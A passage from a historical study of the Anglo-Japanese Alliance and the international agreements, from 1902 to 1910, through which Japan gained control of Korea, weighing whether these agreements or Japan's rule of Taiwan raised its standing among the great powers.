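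Japan had joined the Western powers in putting down a Chinese movement and rescuing diplomats. The British reports were about how well Japanese troops worked with others and how ready the fleet was. Europeans would have regarded Japan's participation as civilized conduct, which could support the demonstration explanation, but it was not colonial government, and Japan did not need a colony to take part.

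They also did not lead directly to an alliance. In August 1900 Balfour thought any resistance to Russia's tightening hold on Manchuria would have to come from China "and perhaps Japan". But that October Britain made an agreement with Germany, which committed both countries to open trade in China and to China's territorial integrity. Japan joined it two weeks later. Adams describes Japan as still "largely an unknown factor" for the British, who had more hope of the United States.

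The German agreement failed its first test. In January 1901 *The Times* published the terms of a secret arrangement that would have made southern Manchuria something like a Russian protectorate. Japan was so alarmed that it considered offering China naval help. Lansdowne, British foreign secretary since November, thought this went too far and wanted to act only with Germany. On 15 March the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told his parliament that the agreement had nothing to do with Manchuria and that Germany did not care what happened there. Britain and Japan then backed China in refusing the Russian terms, without Germany's help, and by mid-April the Russians could see that they had failed.

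### Selborne's argument about ships

Lord Selborne, the First Lord of the Admiralty and Salisbury's son-in-law, made the naval case for an alliance. Chapman traces its main ideas to Selborne's letters between November 1900 and August 1901 with Admiral Sir Edward Seymour, who had commanded the British squadron in China during the Boxer rising. They thought Japan could contain Russia while Britain stayed out of the fighting and kept others out too. Article II of the treaty provides for almost exactly this. In June and July 1901 Bertie made similar proposals at the Foreign Office. He wanted Britain and Japan to help each other against other powers in Korea and the Yangtze region, and pointed out that using the Japanese navy would cost the Treasury nothing extra.

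Selborne put his argument to the cabinet in a memorandum of 4 September 1901. He expected the main battles of a war against France and Russia to take place in the Channel and the Mediterranean, so Britain had to concentrate its ships in what he called "the heart of the Empire". But he also thought Britain had to keep Hong Kong, Singapore and its trade with China. Keeping enough battleships in Asia to match both enemies would weaken Britain in Europe. With Japan as an ally, Britain would not have to send any more, because the two navies together would be stronger in the East than the French and Russian squadrons.

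In June 1902 Britain had four battleships across its China, Australia, East Indies and Pacific stations, and the China squadron alone cost £1.43 million a year to maintain. France had one battleship in those seas and Russia had several, with two more likely to arrive soon. Japan's seven battleships raised the number available against the combined French and Russian fleet from four to eleven. That total slightly overstates the alliance's strength, because the British ships were spread over half the world and the Japanese ships had their own coast to defend, but no other country could have added seven battleships in East Asia.

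The South African War made the cost important, and Sugawara thinks that shortage of money was one reason the alliance appealed to so many in the government. The war also gave Salisbury a reason to delay, because he did not want to commit Britain to Japan until the outcome in South Africa was settled. Lord Walter Kerr, the senior naval officer at the Admiralty, welcomed anything that would relieve the fleet, but he was reluctant to trust an Asian government's word and at times argued that Britain should rely on its own ships against Russia.

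Chapman and Sugawara interpret Balfour's reply of 25 October differently. Balfour told Selborne that the navy was perhaps the most important part of imperial policy, but only a part, and that the policy as a whole was giving him "the greatest anxiety". Chapman reads the reply as a fairly positive response to Selborne's proposal, and Balfour did praise how clearly Selborne had put his case. Sugawara gives more weight to the reservation. Balfour's behaviour over the next two months suggests that Sugawara is right.

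### Balfour's objections and Lansdowne's answer

On 5 November 1901 the British cabinet received Lansdowne's draft, which already required each ally to stay neutral if the other fought one enemy and to join the war if it fought two or more. Salisbury accepted the draft in general. Balfour thought the decision "perhaps rather hasty", and on 12 December he set out his objections to Lansdowne at length.

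Balfour agreed that Britain needed an ally. In 1898 his first choice had been the United States, but President William McKinley had shown little interest, and by 1901 Balfour wanted to join the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. He argued that an alliance with Japan could draw Britain into a worldwide war with Russia and France over "some obscure Russian-Japanese quarrel in Corea". An alliance with Germany might also bring war with both, but Germany could help on the frontier of India, which he considered Britain's weakest point and expected Russia to invade in any war. Japan would be no use there. He also thought that fear of Germany might keep France from joining Russia.

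Balfour added that British interests in East Asia, including Japan's survival, were important but not vital. If Britain fought as an ally of the central European powers, he argued, it would be fighting for its own interests and those of civilization "to an extent which cannot be alleged with regard to Japan".

That sentence considerably weakens the demonstration explanation. Japan had governed Taiwan for more than six years when a senior minister, weighing Japan as an ally in a private letter, raised the subject of civilization himself and counted it against Japan. He presumably thought that Germany's defeat would do more harm to European civilization than Japan's would, and he did not mean that the Japanese were savages. But if Japan's colonial record had changed minds in London, he would at least have had to address it.

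Lansdowne answered the same day. He thought it an advantage that the Japanese alliance covered so little, because Britain would be obliged to fight less often than under an alliance with Germany. He also asked whether Britain would stand by while France and Russia wiped Japan out. If Britain would step in, it might as well say so beforehand and "get what we can out of the bargain". He was arguing that Britain would probably have to save Japan even without a treaty. Balfour did not accept this, and said so two years later, when Japan and Russia were close to war.

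Lansdowne had been thinking about a defensive alliance with Germany since March. According to Lord Newton's biography, *Lord Lansdowne*, he wrote then that it would leave Britain with a foreign policy that was "no longer British but Anglo-German". He also doubted that anyone could reliably tell a defensive war from an offensive one. In May, Salisbury objected that defending the German and Austrian frontiers against Russia was a heavier burden than defending Britain against France. He added that no British government could promise to go to war for a purpose that voters might reject. This last objection also applied to an alliance with Japan, but Britain was less likely to have to act on a promise limited to China and Korea.

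The Germans settled the question on 19 December. Lansdowne suggested to their ambassador, Count Metternich, that the two countries cooperate in particular places where they shared interests. Metternich replied that it had to be "the whole or none". In cabinet the same day, many ministers still wanted Japan to take on obligations in India and Siam. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the chancellor of the exchequer, doubted that the alliance's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and believed that Balfour and Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, largely agreed. Salisbury listed the dangers again in a memorandum of 7 January. No one seems to have had a better alternative, and Balfour agreed to the final draft later that month.

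### What the Japanese government wanted

After the war with China, ministers in Tokyo considered several ways to pursue Japan's aims on the mainland, including an alliance with Britain. The National Diet Library's *Anglo-Japanese Alliance* introduces a document, probably by Itō, that shows policymakers weighing this alliance alongside dealings with Russia, taking Manchuria and absorbing Korea.

Fujii's *The Anglo-Japanese Alliance Negotiation and the Japanese Government, 1901−1902* reconstructs the talks from diplomatic documents that the Japanese Foreign Ministry later published. Hayashi first sounded out the British in April and May 1901 and found them indifferent. Their attitude changed after mid-June, when the powers had settled how much China should pay for the Boxer rising. In July and August the Japanese government hesitated between Britain and Russia. Komura Jutarō became foreign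 minister on 21 September and put forward a Japanese draft. The British tried to reach an understanding with Russia that autumn, and negotiated seriously with Japan only when that failed.

Tokyo wanted Britain to recognise its special position in Korea. In a memorandum of 21 January 1902, quoted by Sugawara, Lansdowne explained that he was trying to satisfy this wish "without at the same time giving too one sided an appearance to the article". This helps explain why Article I placed the words Japan had asked for between a recognition of Korean independence and a mention of British interests in China, which made the text look balanced.

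Itō, who was out of office, nearly spoiled the negotiation. He went to St Petersburg at the end of November to discuss Korea with Russian ministers, while Hayashi was discussing it with Lansdowne. Fujii thinks that Itō and the prime minister, Katsura Tarō, both made this episode worse by misjudging the situation, Itō when he opened the talks and Katsura when he had them broken off before Christmas. Itō then travelled to London and met Lansdowne in January.

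Hayashi was furious about it, if his memoirs are reliable. They began to appear after his death in *Jiji shinpō*, the newspaper that had printed "On Leaving Asia". The Spectator (1913), which summarised an instalment that September, reported that Hayashi had himself advised Tokyo to hurry Britain along by playing on its fear of a Japanese alliance with Russia. He nevertheless denounced Itō for going to St Petersburg at the same time. Itō's journey must have made the threat more convincing than anything Hayashi could have told Lansdowne.

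The memoirs need caution, partly because their accounts of why Germany stayed out of the alliance differ. In the September instalment, Bülow refused to take part because of quarrels with Britain. Two weeks earlier, The Spectator (1913) had reported a previous instalment in which Hayashi described a German proposal for a three-way alliance with Britain and Japan, and according to that summary Japan's objections kept Germany out. The Japanese government confiscated the issue containing the first instalment. Reviewing the English edition, The Spectator (1915) noted that Hayashi's family had not wanted the memoirs published and that the editor plainly distrusted Japan. Hayashi's memory that Lansdowne told him Balfour and Chamberlain favoured including Germany does fit the British papers well.

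Itō's journey suggests that he cared more about Korea than about the prestige of a British alliance. He had been prime minister several times, and he evidently thought an agreement with Russia about Korea might be better than the alliance. Such an agreement would have been a poor substitute if Japan's leaders had mainly wanted the honour of being Britain's ally. Hayashi and Komura, however, may have valued that prestige more than Itō did.

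### Korea as a reason and as a price

Korea mattered in the British discussion for two reasons. First, British officials did not want Russia to have it. Bertie had said so in 1894 and was still saying so in 1901, and Salisbury was willing to help defend the coasts of northern China and Korea to preserve the status quo. Second, Japan's ambition to dominate Korea was part of what made the alliance attractive, because it made Japan the one country with both the ships and a strong reason to resist Russia there.

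By contrast, no British minister quoted by Sugawara argued that Britain would benefit from Japan having a political interest in Korea, which Article I specially recognised. Balfour saw the peninsula as the place where Japan was most likely to drag Britain into a war, and Lansdowne worked on the wording to make the recognition look like a smaller concession. They treated it as something Britain had to concede in return for Japan's help. Britain could do so easily because it had little trade in Korea to lose and the harm fell mainly on the Koreans.

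The 1902 treaty gives the exchange explanation its best support so far, because the two governments became allies and recognised each other's interests in third countries in the same document. But Japan did not rule Korea in 1902. It had a claim, which Russia disputed, and Britain backed the claim because it wanted the Japanese navy on its side. If Siam had asked for recognition of its interests in a neighbouring country, Britain would have refused. The bargain over Korea followed from Japan's strength, and it is difficult to see how the bargain could have produced that strength.

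Taiwan is less prominent in these records. In the arguments that Sugawara reconstructs for 1898 to 1902, ministers discuss Port Arthur, Weihaiwei, the Yangtze, Manchuria, Korea, Persia and above all India. None of them offers Japan's government of Taiwan as a reason to trust Japan or to want it as an ally. Elsewhere, the island appears as a military matter. Chapman reports that in 1895 the Admiralty had to talk Vice-Admiral Fremantle out of seizing the Pescadores to counter the Japanese advance on Taiwan. He also mentions that once Japan held the island, it could begin to free itself from a Danish telegraph company that passed information to the Russians. This was a modest benefit to a future ally, but at the first naval meeting after the alliance, in May 1902, Japan's first request was for access to British cables.

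The Japanese government also saw Taiwan as a territory to protect. Ian Nish's half of Nish and Chapman describes a cabinet discussion in December 1903, shortly before the war with Russia. Ministers worried that a European state might use the crisis to move into Fukien, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan, and threaten the island from there.

Historians disagree mostly about why Britain entered the alliance. Nish, whose two volumes are the standard account, stresses that both countries feared Russian expansion. In Nish, Steeds and Hotta-Lister's *Anglo-Japanese alliance*, he denies that it was a "natural alliance" and argues that naval and military considerations gradually overcame opposition in Britain. Sugawara's thesis relies mainly on Thomas Otte's *The China Question* (2007) for the years when Britain turned to Germany and Russia before Japan. That sequence makes the alliance look more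 like the last option left than a partnership both sides had been moving towards. Otte commented on drafts of the thesis, so the agreement between him and Sugawara is not quite independent. On the financial pressure of the South African War, Sugawara cites Otte and Keith Neilson, who has written on the alliance as part of Britain's wider strategy.

These accounts fit together fairly well. Britain wanted help in East Asia because it feared Russia, and it got that help from Japan because its talks with Germany had failed. Shortage of money helps to explain the timing. Balfour opposed the alliance because he would rather have had Germany as an ally, and in April 1902 he told Selborne that he could hardly believe Britain had much to fear from Germany in the immediate future. Many popular accounts are therefore misleading, about Balfour at least, when they describe the alliance as Britain's first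 step towards the coalition that fought Germany in 1914. None of the three historians' explanations, as Sugawara uses them, depends on what Japan was doing in Taiwan.

### An ally of uncertain rank

The alliance brought Japan prestige. History Today's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Alliance* calls it the first alliance between a European country and an Asian power against a Western rival, though this leaves out the Ottoman Empire. The two governments published the text within a fortnight, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement of Alliance of 1902* (1902), and its obligations were the same for both. Steeds and Nish describe enthusiasm for it in Japan in the early years, before disagreements over Korea and China set in. Japan had got rid of foreign consular courts only in 1899, so a promise from the strongest naval power to fight beside it was bound to look like a rise in status.

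But an alliance did not necessarily mean equality. Britain had fought alongside the Ottoman Empire against Russia in the 1850s and kept its consular courts there. Japan's lower standing was visible in the 1902 treaty, which Hayashi signed as a minister, not an ambassador. Britain had raised its legation in Washington to an embassy in 1893, but the alliance did not lead it to do the same in Tokyo.

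The alliance also did little for Japan's reputation with the officers who had to carry it out. Admiral Sir Cyprian Bridge, who commanded the British squadron in China, said that he admired the Japanese but, according to Chapman, also said that if he had to choose, he would rather live with any Europeans, including the Russians. Kerr tried to withdraw as many ships as possible from East Asia despite a secret naval agreement accompanying the treaty. In the first military talks, in the summer of 1902, the War Office raised the possibility of sending British troops to Manchuria, and Balfour, who had just become prime minister, objected that the Japanese were not offering to help in India.

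Balfour had not changed his mind by December 1903, when war between Japan and Russia looked close. Selborne insisted that Britain "could not permit Japan to be crushed". Balfour replied that nothing in the treaty obliged Britain to join a quarrel that did not immediately concern it. If the alliance meant helping Japan whenever it fell out with Russia, he wrote, it was "absurdly one-sided", because Japan would not help Britain keep France out of Amsterdam or Russia out of India. He thought the Russian fleet was stronger and that Russia could easily occupy Korea. Kerr and the new director of naval intelligence thought Japan had a slightly better chance at first, but expected Russia to gain the advantage if both sides brought up reinforcements.

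Japan had recently failed to buy two warships that British yards were building for Chile, and the British government had stepped in to keep the ships from Russia. Balfour was annoyed at how slow the Japanese had been. Although Japan had been Britain's ally for almost two years, he wrote that the Japanese position, whether they negotiated or fought, was now "almost hopeless, unless they secure an ally".

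## The agreements that gave Japan a free hand in Korea, 1904 to 1910

Japan went to war with Russia in February 1904 without the further ally Balfour thought it needed. By August 1905, when Balfour's government signed a second alliance with Japan, Japanese troops occupied Korea and the Japanese navy had destroyed Russia's Baltic fleet. Britain and the United States had both accepted a Japanese protectorate over Korea before Japan imposed it that November. If the great powers accepted Japan by trading approval of one another's possessions, that trade should be clearest in the agreements about Korea.

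### From a guarantee to a free hand

In January 1904, Emperor Kojong tried to keep Korea out of the war by sending an envoy to Chefoo, on the Chinese coast, to declare the country neutral. According to Kim's *Emperor Gwangmu's Diplomatic Struggles to Protect His Sovereignty before and after 1905* (Gwangmu was Kojong's reign name), the British, German, French and Italian consuls sent supportive replies. Japan landed troops in Korea despite the declaration.

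On 23 February the Korean government signed a protocol with Japan. Japan guaranteed Korea's independence and territorial integrity, and Korea let Japan occupy any places it needed for strategic reasons. Article V, as translated in hkintexts' *New Protocol between Japan and Corea*, barred each government from making agreements with a third power that went against the protocol, unless the other consented. Japan was better placed to enforce this because it had an army in Seoul.

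Another agreement that year gave Korea a Japanese financial adviser. In *Mr. Griscom to Mr. Hay*, Lloyd Griscom, the American minister in Tokyo, told Washington that the adviser was a Harvard graduate and passed on the Japanese foreign minister's assurance that the agreement would not affect Korea's treaties or foreigners' concessions. By April 1905 Japan also controlled the Korean telegraph office, and the Korean foreign ministry had an adviser chosen by Japan.

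In the second alliance treaty, signed in London on 12 August 1905, Britain approved all this and more. The treaty's text, in the FCDO's *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Japan* (1905), differs from the 1902 treaty in four main ways.

| Subject | 1902 | 1905 |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Both allies recognise its independence; Japan has a special interest there | No mention of independence; Japan may take measures of "guidance, control, and protection" |
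| India | Not covered | Covered; Japan accepts British measures near the frontier |
| When an ally must join a war | When the other is fighting two or more powers | When any power makes an unprovoked attack on the other's territory or special interests in the region |
| Duration | Five years | Ten years |

The preamble still promised to preserve China's independence, but no longer Korea's. The only limit on Japan's measures in Korea was that they must not conflict with equal commercial opportunity for all nations, a condition that protected foreign merchants but not Koreans.

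Articles III and IV of the 1905 Anglo-Japanese treaty support the exchange explanation most clearly, since Britain approved Japan's control of Korea and Japan approved Britain's measures to defend the Indian frontier. Britain gained very little from Japan's approval, and Japan gave up nothing by granting it, because Japan had no claims near Afghanistan or Tibet and no way of obstructing Britain there. Britain's main gain was in Article II, which extended Japan's promise of military help to India. In 1901 Balfour had opposed an alliance partly because Japan would be no use in defending India. Four years later, as prime minister, he had a treaty that obliged Japan to fight if Russia attacked India.

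Britain therefore wanted soldiers from Japan, and it gave up little by offering Korea in return. *The United States, Japan and the Pacific Ocean*, a chapter of *Pacific Strife*, records that in April 1901 Ellis Ashmead-Bartlett, a member of parliament, had suggested offering Japan a protectorate over Korea to keep Japan from allying with Russia. By 1905 Britain gave up even less by making the offer, because Japan already held Korea and nobody in London proposed to remove it.

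### Taft and Katsura

Two weeks before the alliance treaty, the American secretary of war, William Howard Taft, had stopped in Tokyo on his way to the Philippines, which the United States had ruled since taking them from Spain. On 27 July he had a long private talk with the prime minister, Katsura Tarō. They agreed on a written record of the talk, and Taft telegraphed it to Washington on 29 July.

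According to the long version in History News Network's *What Historians Make of James Bradley's Claims*, Taft and Katsura discussed the Philippines first. Taft said Japan's only interest there must be to see the islands under a strong and friendly nation like the United States, rather than under "the misrule of the natives, yet unfit for self-government" or an unfriendly European power. Katsura agreed and denied that Japan had any aggressive designs on the Philippines. He then proposed a good understanding between Japan, the United States and Britain, though he recognised that the Americans could not make a formal alliance.

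Korea was the third subject Katsura and Taft discussed. Katsura argued that Korea had been the direct cause of the war and, if left alone, would again make careless agreements with other powers and drag Japan into another war. Taft replied that, in his personal opinion, Japanese troops should establish a suzerainty over Korea, under which it could make no foreign treaties without Japan's consent. He called this "the logical result of the present war". He thought President Theodore Roosevelt would agree but said he had no authority to promise it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Taft-Katsura Memorandum* reports that on 31 July Roosevelt cabled Taft that the conversation was "absolutely correct in every respect" and asked him to tell Katsura that he confirmed every word.

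The memorandum stayed secret for nearly twenty years. Taft did not intend to show it even to Griscom, the American minister in Tokyo, unless Secretary of State Elihu Root agreed. ICAS's *The Taft-Katsura Agreed Memorandum* (1905), which reproduces the documents, shows that the historian Tyler Dennett published it in October 1924 under the title "President Roosevelt's Secret Pact with Japan". Many Koreans still remember it in those terms. Halpin (2013), in *Teddy Roosevelt and the Taft-Katsura Agreement*, writes from experience teaching in Korea that the two names almost always prompt a long account of how America betrayed Korea in return for the Philippines.

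American specialists have mostly disagreed. History News Network quotes Lewis Gould, a historian of Roosevelt's presidency, who wrote that "There was no bargain as such" and that the two governments had only restated their positions. It also cites Raymond Esthus, who found no significant evidence that Roosevelt secretly gave up Korea in return for Japan's acceptance of American rule in the Philippines, and John Gilbert Reid, who conceded that the memorandum was secret but argued that it was not a treaty and imposed no obligations. Sadao Asada, a Japanese diplomatic historian, describes the memorandum as American approval of Japanese control over Korea in return for a Japanese disavowal. Kim also calls it a trade-off.

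The text does not make either assurance depend on the other. But diplomats often leave conditions unstated, so a better test is whether either government would have acted differently without the other's assurance. It is fairly clear that Roosevelt would not have. On 28 January 1905, six months before Taft reached Tokyo, he wrote that the United States could not possibly interfere for the Koreans against Japan, and added, "They could not strike one blow in their own defense." Kim quotes this, but it counts against his reading, because Japan did not need to offer anything for a concession Roosevelt had already decided on. The Japanese side is harder to judge because, as "The World and Japan" Database's *The Taft - Katsura Agreement* (1905) notes, a fire destroyed the related documents in Japan.

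Gould is probably right that the exchange between Taft and Katsura was not a bargain, but it was more than "only a conversation". Taft said he had no authority, but Roosevelt then gave it to him by cable. Katsura knew from August that the Americans would not oppose a protectorate over Korea.

Neither Taft nor Katsura mentioned Taiwan. Taft gave the war and the presence of Japanese troops as his reason for accepting Japanese control, and he did not discuss how well Japan governed anyone. A supporter of the demonstration explanation could still fairly point out that both men thought some peoples could not manage their own affairs, Filipinos in Taft's opinion and Koreans in Katsura's, and that Taft readily counted the Japanese among the peoples who could manage others.

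### Korea's treaty with the United States

Kojong relied on Korea's own 1882 treaty with the United States. Under Article I, in the official text published by GovInfo, if other powers should "deal unjustly or oppressively with either Government", the other would use its good offices once informed of the case, meaning it would help the parties reach a friendly settlement. The article did not oblige the United States to send military forces, and Kim reports little agreement among scholars on whether it created a binding obligation.

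That summer Roosevelt was mediating the peace conference between Russia and Japan in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Kojong wanted Korea to take part. His ministers sent Syngman Rhee, who later became South Korea's first president, but Washington replied that he had no proper authority to represent the emperor. In the September peace treaty, Russia also accepted Japan's claims in Korea. Kim contrasts Roosevelt's help for Japan at Portsmouth with his refusal to help Korea. The contrast is fair, though Russia and Japan had both agreed to his mediation, and Japan would hardly have agreed to it over Korea.

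On 16 October Kojong wrote to Roosevelt. He wrote in Chinese to get past Japanese surveillance and entrusted the letter to Homer Hulbert, an American teacher in Seoul, to deliver. Historians had long known of the letter, but the original was found in the Library of Congress only in April 2026. In Hulbert's English version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Gojong's 1905 letter to US president found after 121 years* (2026), Kojong argued that Japan had taken the position of an enlightened power and could not break its word without "losing in the minds of all thoughtful people the moral prestige" that its principles had earned.

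Kojong was appealing to the standard of civilization, predicting that Japan would lose standing if it took over a country whose independence it had guaranteed the year before. He had reason to hope so because, according to *Early American Perceptions of Korea and Washington's Korea Policy, 1882-1905*, American diplomats in Seoul had come to see Japanese designs on Korea as plain aggression. Their superiors in Washington did not act on that view.

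Itō Hirobumi brought a treaty to Seoul in November and put it to the Korean cabinet on the 17th, with the Japanese minister and the commander of the Japanese troops present. Edwin Morgan, the American minister, reported four days later that Japanese gendarmes and police had surrounded the building, and that the Korean ministers "cannot be considered to have acted entirely as free agents". Two of the eight objected outright. After five approved, Itō declared the agreement valid, and the foreign minister's seal was put on the document at about half past one in the morning, according to *Japan–Korea Treaty of 1905*. Kim writes that the Japanese side had snatched the seal. Kojong never ratified the treaty.

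The Office of the Historian's *Agreement between the governments of Japan and Korea* (1905) has five short articles. They gave Japan control of Korea's foreign relations and barred Korea from making new international agreements except through Japan. A Japanese resident-general in Seoul would direct diplomatic affairs and could see the Korean emperor in private. Japan promised to maintain the dignity of Korea's imperial house. The arrangement was to last until Korea had attained "national strength", but the treaty included no way to decide when that had happened.

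Under Article II, Japan also agreed to carry out Korea's existing treaties with other powers, and it told those powers that it would respect their commercial interests. This clause largely explains why the treaties did not protect Korea. They stayed in force, so foreign powers kept their privileges there, including consular courts, but the right to invoke the treaties on Korea's behalf passed to Japan.

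Japan's minister in Washington sent Root the text on 23 November. According to the Office of the Historian's *List of papers, with subjects of correspondence*, Root ordered the American legation out of Seoul the next day, and Japan expressed its appreciation on 27 November. Hulbert delivered Kojong's letter on 25 November, still unaware of the treaty. That day, Root (1905) announced in *The Secretary of State to the Diplomatic Officers of the United States* that America would in future deal with Korean matters through the Japanese foreign office.

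Kim argues that the State Department delayed Hulbert on purpose, which seems likely from the dates. Morgan had warned Washington in October that an envoy was coming, and officials would not see Hulbert until Japan had reported the treaty. The promise of 1882 depended on the United States being told of Korea's case, and American officials could postpone that by making the envoy wait.

Kojong telegraphed Hulbert that Japan had extorted the treaty "at the point of the sword" and that it was void, and the State Department had the message by mid-December. Another envoy, Min Yeong-chan, came from Paris to see Root, who would not accept a request from someone without legal authority to make it. The same objection had stopped Rhee, and it was almost impossible to meet because Japan controlled the foreign ministry and the telegraph. Any Korean who could get a message out had to do it unofficially,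 and the Americans then turned him away for that reason. *The Japanese Chargé to the Secretary of State* (Hioki, 1905), a note from the Japanese legation dated 12 December, announced that Korea's legation in Washington was closing.

The United States, which had been the first Western country to open a legation in Seoul, was also the first to close one. Some of the remaining diplomats compared its departure to rats leaving a wreck. The other powers closed their legations or reduced them to consulates. Wilson reported in *Chargé Wilson to the Secretary of State* (1906) that from 1 February foreign consuls in Seoul would take local business to the Japanese residency-general instead of the Korean government.

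Dennett later defended Roosevelt by claiming that Kojong himself had betrayed Korea from "the most sordid of motives". Kim's documents make that hard to believe. Kojong paid a former American minister, Horace Allen, to find an influential lobbyist in Washington, but Allen gave up in February 1906. Kojong also gave a British reporter a sealed statement that denied his consent and offered to accept a joint protectorate of the powers for up to five years. In June he addressed letters to nine heads of state. Kim does not show that a more scrupulous president could have saved Korea. The United States could have offered to mediate, but Japan could have declined. The United States could also have kept its legation open, which would at least have slowed the protectorate.

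Francis Rey, a French professor of international law, concluded in early 1906 that the treaty was void, partly because of the pressure on those who signed. He called Japan's conduct shameful in "a civilized country", taking for granted that Japan was one.

### The mission to The Hague

Kojong made his last attempt at the Second Peace Conference in The Hague, where representatives of more than forty states met from June to October 1907. Russia, which was organising the conference, supported him at first. It invited Korea in October 1905 and still had the country on its list in April 1906. Han traces the loss of that support in *Japan's Response to Korea's Dispatch of Special Envoy*. A new Russian foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, wanted to concentrate on Europe and improve relations with Japan. He gave way over the Russian consul-general's credentials, which Russia had at first addressed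 to the Korean emperor, and in October 1906 the Russian minister in Tokyo told Japan that Korea would not be invited.

The Japanese government noticed that this was not a promise to keep the Koreans out. French officials told it what they knew of Kojong's plans, and on 19 May 1907 Itō, now resident-general, was able to report Hulbert's part in the scheme to Tokyo.

Three Korean envoys reached The Hague in late June with a statement from Kojong that the protectorate was invalid. They were Yi Sang-sŏl, a former deputy prime minister; Yi Chun, a lawyer; and Yi Wi-jong, the youngest, who spoke French, English and Russian. An extract from Alexis Dudden's *Japan's Colonization of Korea* (2005), in Far Outliers' *How Korea Became Illegal in 1907* (2007), explains why nobody would hear the statement. The 1905 agreement gave Japan control of Korea's foreign relations, so Korea could not send delegates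 to an international conference, even to argue that the agreement was void. Dudden writes that only the Russian envoy paid them much attention. If so, this was against orders. Han reports that Izvolsky had told the head of the Russian delegation, who also chaired the conference, to have no contact with them.

They did better with journalists. Koen De Ceuster, a historian at Leiden, calls them "skilled spin doctors" in the summary printed in London Korean Links' *BAKS conference report #7* (2007). They persuaded reporters to publish their argument that the protectorate was unlawful and their accusation that Japan had brought torture back to Korea. Yi Chun died in his hotel during the mission, possibly of blood poisoning, though a North Korean stamp shows him killing himself in front of the delegates.

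No government withdrew its recognition of the protectorate after this publicity, and Russia signed an agreement with Japan that same July. If the demonstration explanation were right, the publicity should have done Japan some harm.

Kojong lost his throne because of the mission. A telegram of 8 July in Papers Past's *The Question of Status* reported that when Itō questioned him, he disowned the envoys and said their credentials were forged, though he was believed to have paid their expenses. Ten days later the Korean premier, Yi Wan-yong, asked him to abdicate and suggested that he go to Tokyo to apologise, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Emperor Invited to Abdicate*. He abdicated in favour of his son on 19 July. A treaty of 24 July barred the Korean government from taking any domestic measure without Japanese approval, and Japan then disbanded the Korean army.

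### Whether the agreements made Japan an equal

The talks behind the Hague affair provide the best evidence for the exchange explanation. Itō wanted Russia to keep the Koreans out of the Hague conference and, if possible, to accept the eventual annexation of Korea. Russia understood this and, in return for accepting the "future development" of relations between Japan and Korea, wanted Japan to recognise Russia's superior position in the Chinese borderlands. When the talks stalled, Itō tried to put pressure on Russia by settling with France first. France signed in June 1907 and Russia in July.

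These were real bargains between imperial powers, and Japan took part as an equal. Rumours had reached Paris that a Japanese general had drawn up plans to invade Indochina, and both France and Russia wanted to be free of worry in Asia so that they could face Germany. They valued Japan's goodwill because Japan could threaten Indochina and the Russian Far East. Japan asked for Korea in return, but its ability to threaten those territories did not depend on controlling Korea.

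The dates support the same conclusion. Britain sent Japan an ambassador in December 1905, a year and a half before the French and Russian agreements. The alliance treaty of August 1905 came before the embassy, and Hayashi Tadasu signed it as a minister, so it could have helped to raise Japan's rank. But by then Japan had beaten Russia, and Britain was asking for its help in defending India, so the treaty was much more likely a result of Japan's strength than a cause of it.

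These agreements reflected the rank Japan already had, but they also added to it, because each one made it more normal for the other powers to consult Japan. In November 1908 Japan's envoy in Washington, Takahira Kogorō, exchanged notes with Root. The Directory and Chronicle's *Agreement between Japan and the United States* (1910) records that the notes began by describing both countries as "holding important outlying insular possessions" in the Pacific. Japan's possessions must have included Taiwan, so the colony had a modest place in the language Japan used to present itself as America's peer.

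Victory over Russia gave the other powers a reason to treat Japan as an equal, and the agreements made this routine. Korea's experience supports this sequence. Korea had treaties with most of the same governments and appealed to them in correct legal form, as far as Japan's surveillance allowed, but it had no army that any of them needed or feared.

### Annexation and the old tariff

According to the National Diet Library, Katsura, who was prime minister again, probably drafted the memorandum that preceded the annexation treaty of 22 August 1910. Yi Wan-yong signed the treaty for Korea, and the resident-general, Terauchi Masatake, signed for Japan. *Treaty Regarding the Annexation of Korea to the Empire of Japan* (1910), in "The World and Japan" Database, presents the annexation as a gift in which the emperor of Korea cedes all rights of sovereignty and the emperor of Japan accepts.

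Japan published the treaty on 29 August with a declaration to the ten countries that had treaties or most-favoured-nation treatment in Korea ("The World and Japan" Database, *Declarations as to the Annexation of Korea to the Empire of Japan*, 1910). Japan told them that the Korean government had failed to keep order despite four years of reform, and that annexation would bring peace, prosperity and safety for foreign residents. Korea's treaties would lapse, and foreigners there would come under Japanese jurisdiction, although consular courts could finish the cases already before them.

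In the declaration, Japan also offered to keep Korea's import and export duties unchanged for ten years and to apply them to trade between Korea and Japan. During that time, foreign ships could keep carrying goods between Korean open ports, and between those ports and the open ports of Japan. Korea's existing open ports would all stay open except Masampo, and Japan would add a new one.

British and American merchants had reason to want such promises. *The United States, Japan and the Pacific Ocean* describes how Japan introduced import tariffs in Taiwan and British companies there had to leave within years because they could not compete with Japanese imports. Thomas Millard, an American journalist, wrote in 1906 that American business was profiting from the Japanese occupation of Korea. By 1909 he thought Japan was reserving the country for its own businesses, as it had done with Taiwan.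 The ten-year tariff was meant to reassure people with these concerns. It kept Korea's duties fixed until 1920, although Japan regained control of its own in 1911.

Japan offered much less on jurisdiction. It ended the foreign courts in Korea by declaration. It could do this only because it had already won legal equality, so the annexation cannot have caused that equality.

### The Iljinhoe

Some Koreans had asked for union with Japan. The Iljinhoe, or "Advance in Unity Society", formed in 1904 during the war with Russia and quickly became the country's largest political organisation. Vipan Chandra, reviewing Yumi Moon's *Populist Collaborators* (2013), gives estimates of 100,000 to 500,000 members. Several early leaders came from the Independence Club, a reform movement of the 1890s. Many local members had belonged to the Tonghak, whose rebellion Japanese troops had helped crush ten years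 earlier.

The society wanted a limited monarchy, a national assembly and protection for people's lives and property. Its members thought the court and the *yangban*, Korea's hereditary elite, were the main obstacles. They admired Japan's achievements, and some believed its promise that Asian countries could prosper together under Japanese guidance and keep the Western empires out. According to a summary of Moon's book from the Stanford Department of History, they would give up the monarchy's sovereignty if this secured the people's rights and equality.

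Members began by refusing to pay the royal household's miscellaneous levies, and used some of the money to found a school. In some districts they collected taxes themselves, according to their own idea of what was fair. Chandra compares the society there to a small state within the state, and also mentions heavy-handed and lawless behaviour by its followers.

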